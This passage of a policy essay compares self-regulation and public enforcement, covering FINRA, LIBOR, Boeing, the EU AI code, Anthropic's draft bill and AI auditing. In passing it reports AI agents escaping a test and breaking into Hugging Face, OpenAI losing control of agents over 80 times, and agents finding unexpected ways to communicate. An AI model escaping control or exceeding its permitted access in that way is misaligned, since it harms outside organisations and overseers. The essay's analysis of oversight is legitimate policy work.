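This is some of the clearest evidence that government pressure makes a self-regulator enforce its rules, since the members and the rule had not changed. It is also evidence that giving a supervisor legal powers isn't enough. The SEC had all its post-1975 powers in 1990, yet six years passed between the Trading Committee's discussion and the SEC's report. Academics and journalists warned publicly about the problem before the SEC opened its inquiry, which they could do partly because outsiders could study Nasdaq's quotes.

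The SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and created separate subsidiaries to run the market and to regulate it. The settlement required further changes:

- Staff would handle disciplinary matters independently of the members' commercial interests.
- Professional hearing officers would preside over hearings, and industry committees would lose their power to block cases.
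- An internal audit staff would report directly to the board.
- The NASD would build an electronic record that followed each order from start to finish.
- A new rule would explicitly forbid market makers to coordinate their quotes or retaliate against a dealer for competing.

The NASD also committed to spending an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. These reforms covered both monitoring and the decision to prosecute. Industry members kept a majority on each hearing panel because they understood the market.

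They didn't solve every problem. Investment Executive reports that a later SEC investigation found that Nasdaq employees had noticed suspicious trading by a member firm but not told the NASD's regulatory subsidiary. The separation had made the regulators more independent of the market, but it also made them depend on Nasdaq's staff to report what they saw.

### The Alpine case

Since the SEC's 1996 report on a private body that was too lenient, courts have had to decide what happens when such a body is severe. Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage, has fought FINRA since 2019, when FINRA accused it of charging customers unreasonable fees and misusing their assets. The AltsWire article *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine's Challenge to FINRA's Authority* reports that, according to FINRA's hearing panel, Alpine had treated customers' securities as abandoned and moved them into its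 own accounts. It had also charged $1,500 to withdraw a securities certificate.

In March 2022 the panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and permanently stop the misconduct, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and the appeal suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop the misconduct, according to a case summary by Midpage (2023). By April 2023, FINRA had concluded that Alpine had violated that order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm. Under its rules, the expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it.

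Alpine had already sued in October 2022, arguing that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. It relied partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties. Under the doctrine, private bodies may help regulate an industry only if public officials remain in charge.

According to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine in the expedited proceeding until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or Alpine's time to ask for a review had run out. The court found that Alpine was likely to win on the nondelegation argument and faced irreparable harm in the meantime. A brokerage firm that has to close during a review may have no customers left if it wins. But the ruling was narrow and preliminary, and Sidley's *Securities Enforcement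 and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the judges split two to one on FINRA's broader authority.

FINRA changed its rules so that an expedited expulsion has to wait for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. FINRA's internal appeals body upheld part of the original decision and expelled Alpine.

The rest of the lawsuit went back to the district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on April 23, 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. The eighth, that firms facing FINRA's penalties are entitled to a jury, had to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Howell held that FINRA is a private body, and that Congress may give it this role because it "is subordinate to the SEC". The SEC can change any FINRA rule at any time and review any FINRA disciplinary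 decision.

Critics doubt that this control is as strong as it sounds. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because FINRA's own proceedings produce the record that the SEC reviews (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). Kennedy has an interest in the matter, but he has a point, because if a hearing leaves out evidence that would have helped a firm, even an honest reviewer may never learn of it.

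The law is still unsettled. Alpine said it would appeal again, and in October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the fines FINRA imposes through its in-house process, as Corso (2026) reports in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*.

### Does supervision make a private body too slow?

Frazier thinks FINRA's history is a warning for people who want a similar body for AI. The SEC once held its power in reserve, Frazier writes, but is now directly involved in oversight. Supporters of a private body for AI like the idea mainly because it could hire experts and update its rules faster than a government agency. But the more power such a body has over companies, the more supervision the Constitution requires, and supervision brings approvals, appeals and delay. Under loose supervision, a private body exercises public power without answering to the public,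 while tight supervision makes it about as slow as a government agency.

FINRA's procedures partly support his argument. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a rule proposed by FINRA to approve or reject it. If an AI body on the same schedule had proposed a rule about agents in mid-May 2026, the month OpenAI's agents found unexpected ways to communicate, the supervising agency could have taken until January 2027 to decide. That would have been six months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Discipline can take even longer, and Alpine was still in court seven years after FINRA's complaint.

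The usual reply is that the government doesn't have to review everything in advance. Frazier himself argues that the procedure should depend on the severity of the decision. Private experts could keep updating technical standards and carrying out audits, while decisions to punish a company or keep it out of the market would need prompt review by an agency. Hoefer makes a similar proposal, with federal review of serious sanctions before they take effect. (Frazier would also divide the work among several specialized bodies.)

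FINRA's figures suggest that this need not take much of an agency's time. If the SEC had reviewed every expulsion in advance from 2020 to 2025, it would have considered about three a year. Fines and routine examinations could have continued as before.

But the proposal works only if the government keeps the power to step in elsewhere. Judge Howell relied on the SEC's control over FINRA's rules as well as its review of penalties. An AI body would be harder to defend in court if no agency could stop it from changing its binding rules. A compromise might let technical rules take effect at once and let the agency cancel them later, so supervision would cause delay only when the agency objected.

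Severe sanctions can also be the most urgent. FINRA used its expedited process because it believed Alpine was still harming customers, and the appeals court's ruling means such customers may have to wait for protection. Frazier suggests temporary safeguards while a company appeals. Alpine was already under roughly this kind of safeguard, the order to stop, and FINRA says the firm violated it 35,000 times.

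AI would make it harder to separate severe sanctions from minor ones. A brokerage firm can pay a fine and keep trading, but a frontier developer may lose more from delaying a model by two months than from any fine. Almost every penalty strong enough to deter a developer might therefore need the agency's review. Frazier recommends fixed deadlines for that review, which would limit the delay. But to meet a deadline of a few weeks, the agency would need its own experts on frontier models, and Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) lists the government's shortage of such experts among the main reasons for turning to a private body.

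## The view that enforcement belongs to public authority

FINRA's penalties work because a broker that defies them can't legally stay in business. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, take this as evidence for government regulation rather than self-regulation. They point out that FINRA enforces laws Congress passed as well as standards the industry wrote. They also quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing.

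People who hold this view would let companies help write safety standards, but they want public officials to investigate breaches and decide on penalties. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, who calls self-regulation "a small part of a broader regulatory framework — not a substitute for it".

### The argument

The argument for public enforcement is that a consortium's members vote on its rules and penalties, but the victims of a breach are often outsiders. Investors who overpaid on Nasdaq had no seat on the NASD's Trading Committee, and Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Members will take an outsider's losses into account only if those losses also hurt the members, through damage to their reputation, a lawsuit or a new law.

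The members also decide what counts as a breach. They can write a rule too vague to enforce, as the chemical manufacturers did, or withdraw a rule that becomes expensive to follow, as several AI companies did with their pledges to pause.

A private body also has less power than a public authority to gather evidence. It can ask for documents as a condition of membership, but it can't search an office or make anyone testify under oath, and a member that dislikes the request can resign. Philadelphia Electric at first refused to show INPO its own investigation into the sleeping operators. FINRA gets records from brokers because the law requires them to be members.

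Finally, a voluntary scheme can delay a law. Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts that companies will do just enough to make campaigning for regulation not worthwhile. Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government puts off writing laws suited to a new technology. They mainly mean old laws stretched to cover new problems, but a pledge can also give Congress a reason to wait. It is hard to show that the AI pledges have delayed legislation, because a divided Congress might have passed nothing without them.

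Nuclear power is a partial counterexample. Utilities pressured one another over risks to the public because an accident anywhere threatened all of them. The argument for public enforcement is therefore strongest where a breach makes money for members and outsiders are harmed without noticing, as happened with LIBOR.

### How banks rigged LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was supposed to measure what it cost big banks to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, began publishing it in 1986. Lenders around the world used it to set the interest on mortgages and business loans, and traders used it in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. By 2012, contracts with a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on LIBOR.

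Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow shortly before 11 a.m. It didn't need to have borrowed anything. For most of the 2000s the dollar panel had 16 banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight.

This made it harder for one bank to move the rate, but not impossible. Suppose a bank in the middle group should have submitted 5.00 percent but submitted 4.90 percent. The calculation now discards its submission as too low, and a bank at 4.96 percent, which would otherwise have been discarded, takes its place. The average falls by 0.04 ÷ 8 = 0.005 percentage points. For a trader with $10 billion of contracts that pay three months' interest, this is worth $125,000.

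Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays in June 2012 and published a notice describing at least 257 requests from the bank's derivatives traders between 2005 and 2009. The traders asked the employees who submitted the bank's rates to nudge LIBOR, or its euro counterpart, up or down, and those employees often did. Traders at other banks made such requests too, and one promised to open a bottle of Bollinger in thanks.

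During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason to submit rates that were too low. The association published each bank's submission, and a high rate suggested that other banks considered that bank risky. Managers at Barclays told the submitters to keep their rates close to those of other banks to avoid bad publicity.

### Why the bankers' association did not stop it

The association could see that some submissions looked odd, but each was an estimate that the bank could always defend. Proof of cheating was in the banks' internal messages and phone recordings, which the association had no power to seize. The value of *p* in the deterrence condition was therefore close to zero for any bank whose traders didn't confess.

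The association also had little reason to investigate thoroughly. The banks funded it, and bankers dominated the committee that oversaw LIBOR. It sold licenses to use the rate, so admitting that the rate was unreliable would have hurt its business. Its main sanction was to remove a bank from the panel, which would have drawn public attention to the problem.

In the spring of 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported doubts about whether the submissions were honest. The association threatened to remove any bank caught misreporting and reviewed how it ran LIBOR. It then tightened its oversight slightly but kept the basic method.

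### What the authorities did

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, began investigating in 2008. It and other authorities obtained the messages and recordings. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities, and its chief executive resigned within days. UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion that December. Penalties across the industry eventually passed $9 billion.

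In 2012 the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, to review LIBOR. He recommended taking it away from the bankers' association and basing submissions on real transactions as far as possible. In 2013 submitting to LIBOR and running it became regulated activities, and rigging it became a specific crime. A new administrator took over in 2014. Too few banks were making the kind of loans to one another that LIBOR measured to support a reliable rate, so regulators eventually phased it out, and the panel for the dollar rate made its last submissions in June 2023.

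This is good evidence for the premise about compulsion, because banks had been watching each other's submissions for years and the penalties came only after officials read the messages.

The LIBOR scandal is weaker evidence that a public authority would have prevented the abuse. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed misreporting in 2008, and its president sent the Bank of England proposals for reform. The Financial Services Authority's internal auditors later found that the agency had also missed warnings. The Barclays fine came seven years after the first requests described in the notice. A trial judge also misdirected the jury that convicted Tom Hayes, the best-known trader jailed over LIBOR, so Britain's Supreme Court quashed his conviction in 2025.

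### An aviation regulator for AI

Some AI executives now say they want a public authority over their own companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft.

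Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. The government could then block a model or have it withdrawn. He had previously argued only for transparency, because he thought rules written before the risks were clear would require useless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

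The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. An agency could seek penalties for a missing evaluation or report, and the penalties would increase with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

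This fixes several gaps in the White House Accord, which has no penalties and no supervising agency. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* adds that startups lack the lawyers and technical staff that the biggest companies already have for a complicated certification process. The revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this objection by exempting small companies, but they don't help a startup that is about to cross them.

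### Boeing and the FAA

The FAA is an awkward model, because it relied on Boeing to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The law allows the FAA to delegate certification tasks to manufacturers. Boeing employees reviewed designs and test results on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

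In its final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about safety problems and not passed them on. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

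Boeing also withheld information directly. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group didn't learn how widely MCAS could operate, and pilots' manuals left the system out. Boeing had a strong commercial motive to keep training requirements low. According to the House report, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

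So a public regulator, like a trade association, can end up depending on the company for its evidence. This weakness may be worse for the public in one way in a regulator, since people trust an official certificate more than an industry badge.

But after the crashes, the FAA could do things that no trade association could. It grounded the planes in the United States for 20 months, although it acted only after many other countries had. The grounding and its consequences cost Boeing billions of dollars. Congress then changed the law to give the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act for it, and to penalize managers who interfere with them. A public authority can have a very large *S* while leaving *p* to the company.

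The same risk applies to Amodei's proposal, which would allow either an agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government to do the testing. If the agency has few experts of its own, it will have to rely on the private organizations and may struggle to judge their work. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would ideally be able to carry out evaluations itself, which could eventually replace private evaluators. Boeing's case suggests that building this ability should be an early priority.

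### Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework. The table compares the framework with the draft as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

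| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | An evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm, or the company has not completed a proper evaluation | The model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
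| Who decides | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Under the court procedure, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each company and its models periodically, and the company could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it to the department. If the department agreed, it would ask the judge to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

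Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thinks the government would hardly ever win. His comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. According to Calvin, the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give its conclusions no deference. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

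Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came from California law. The numbers did, but California uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for. The draft uses them to limit when the government may act, and also requires the risk to be imminent.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents AI companies have reported caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bill's test is future risk, so the government could still argue that agents able to break into one company might soon do far worse elsewhere. But it would have to persuade a judge that such harm was imminent, and a near miss is poor evidence of that. The draft would at least require a company to report a model that escaped and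 got into outside systems, and let a judge stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

Not all reactions to the draft were hostile. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable." He said it went further than other frontier developers' proposals but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. That bill would have a Commerce Department official write binding rules and license evaluators, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). By contrast, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, objected that the draft's definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

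Anthropic has promised to revise its draft bill. In remarks reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino agreed that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power, and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

The episode supports the premise about members setting the rules, since a company can also influence the rules a legislature sets. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report, citing unnamed sources, that the three senators were close to agreeing on a bill of their own when disagreements with Anthropic put it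 on hold. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. But a company's opponents can lobby Congress too, and in this case they won at least a promise of changes within days of the leak.

### The European code and its fines

The European Union already has such an arrangement in force. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Those offering the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good security.

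A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they are meeting these duties. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

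This removes the limit that *V*, the value of membership, puts on a voluntary body's penalties. A company can stay out of the code at no direct cost, but to escape the fines it would have to leave the European market. The code also keeps the main claimed benefit of self-regulation, because companies with technical knowledge helped shape it. The Commission still has to detect violations before it can fine a company, which requires staff who can tell a thorough risk assessment from a superficial one.

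### California's suit against OpenAI

California has used much older laws. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

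IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people.

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. The complaint says OpenAI told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them were cyberattacks. Still, no industry body has published a similar figure, and none could have required OpenAI to provide one.

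The financial penalty may be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would not deter OpenAI. But the court could count many more violations. The state is also asking it to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, and these remedies could cost far more.

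OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's objection has some merit as a point about fairness, because Anthropic's models also entered other organizations' systems, but it is less convincing as a defense.

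The suit could give voluntary promises more force, because a company that publishes a safety promise and then breaks it may have misled the public. But it could also lead companies to promise less. A law requiring certain safeguards would avoid this problem, since the duty would apply whether or not a company had promised anything.

Anthropic's draft bill might have made part of this case impossible. Calvin read one provision as stopping states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model's development or use. Cimino said the draft preserves state liability law and that Anthropic would revise the language to give states a clearer role.

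### Can government do the job?

Frontier AI develops faster than federal agencies write rules, as Hoefer argues in the Washington Examiner. The FRONTIER Act would set a 180-day deadline for three sets of rules. That is quick for a federal agency but, like the SEC's reviews of FINRA's rules, too slow for a danger that develops within a couple of months. An agency could respond faster if it already had broad powers to inspect and suspend models and did not need a new rule for each danger.

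A public enforcer would also need to keep its experts. In *Remarks by Commissioner Crenshaw Before SEC Speaks*, Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, said "we pushed out our staff" and described the loss as perhaps the most devastating of the agency's recent changes. It is a problem equally for supporters of public enforcement and for anyone relying on the SEC to supervise FINRA.

The harder objection to public enforcement is political. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to restrict what foreigners can buy, to make Anthropic disable its newest models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company halted access on June 12 and restored it on July 1. The White House then pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. They cite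 two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute.

The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the company has reason to fear that officials might use a broad shutdown power against companies they dislike and spare their friends. Bullock acknowledges that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to weaken the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

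Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to shut down a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Anthropic's June framework contains a possible compromise, in which the government could impose a temporary restriction in an emergency, and the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could act within hours but would have to justify the decision to a judge soon afterwards, which nobody had to do in June.

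## Whether auditors can see enough, and will report what they see

Judges, regulators and trade association boards all need evidence before they can punish a company, and the four views of enforcement disagree first about whom to trust to find it. Supporters of peer discipline would send inspectors from other companies, as INPO does. People who want government to back self-regulation usually accept private auditors under public supervision, while those who favor public authority want officials with the legal power to demand documents. Anyone who thinks codes fail without penalties will expect an audit to change little unless somebody acts on it.

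An auditor can miss a breach, or see it and leave it out of the report. Economists have learned a good deal from a large experiment in India about why auditors leave things out.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater. The safeguards were good on paper. An audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing a false report.

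*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator assumed that the audits were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports.

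The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system for two years in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
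3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20 percent re-check rate poses a serious risk to an auditor who invents many readings. If an auditor invented ten, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of being re-checked, the chance of at least one re-check would be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent.

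Toward the end, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't know that anyone might re-check their work. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors had also reported 73 percent of the plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Readings just under the limit presumably attracted less suspicion than very low ones.

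Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired them. So the improvement can't have come just from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

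About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction relative to the variation among plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The experiment hadn't changed the pollution limits or the penalties, but the plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. In the deterrence condition, *S* was already large, and honest auditing raised *p*.

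Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depended on one another, because plants could still have bribed randomly assigned auditors if there were no re-checks, and auditors could still have won customers with a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules, since auditors placed 39 percent of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

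This experiment is the best available evidence that private auditors can do honest work. It also favors the view that self-regulation needs government behind it, because outsiders controlled the auditors' assignments and pay, and a regulator could close the plant. It doesn't show that an industry body could get the same result if its own members ran the pool.

### Credit ratings and a factory in Karachi

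Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the organization selling a bond has usually paid for the grade. A bank selling mortgage securities could therefore choose the agency that graded most generously. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

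Bad forecasting could explain much of this, since few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest incentives also mattered. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

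Fear of losing its reputation doesn't always keep an auditor honest, though the usual defense of letting companies pay for their own audits is that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed when the fraud came out. The threat of collapse is real, but it didn't stop Andersen from approving the books. Reputation also encourages accuracy only if the people an auditor needs to please want accuracy. Investors do, but in Gujarat the plants hired the auditors and wanted leniency.

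After Enron, Congress created a private nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this. Companies also still pay the auditors who examine them. In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to accept a milder reform. They agreed to charge upfront, so that their fees depended less on whether the issuer liked the rating.

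A certificate can mislead even when the danger is physical and visible. On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. A few weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA relied on an inspection by a Pakistani subcontractor.

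A court later concluded that arsonists had started the fire, but this doesn't excuse the condition of the exits. A manager can unlock a door for an inspection, but bars on a window are harder to hide. Before the fire, nobody re-checked the inspections as the colleges did in Gujarat, so it is unclear whether the inspectors missed these dangers or ignored them. Either way, they had little reason to pursue safety problems. The factory was the certifier's customer and wanted the certificate to satisfy foreign buyers, and its workers had no say in who inspected it.

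### What an AI auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which auditors with access to information the public can't see would check whether an AI company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended harmful behavior, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

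They would also audit the whole company, including its computing hardware, the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this approach, because it happened during a test inside OpenAI. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's products would have had no reason to examine that test.

The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

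| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
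| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor needs deeper access at each level. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internal workings, the training process, records of the company's computing use, governance records such as minutes, and staff interviews. To protect trade secrets, a company could show its most sensitive documents to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarize material that the company can't safely hand over, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

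Brundage and colleagues also address the incentives that failed in Gujarat. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" similar to the accounting body that Congress created after Enron.

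The paper lists authors from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three research organizations that evaluate AI models and would get more work from an audit requirement. But they know from experience what companies are reluctant to show. All three have since signed agreements with OpenAI that show how much a developer will currently agree to.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI said the pilots also support its audit pledge under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

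thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of each assessment. Some of the assessors will get checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI has agreed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged |
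| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, selected tests and results, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside a model during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

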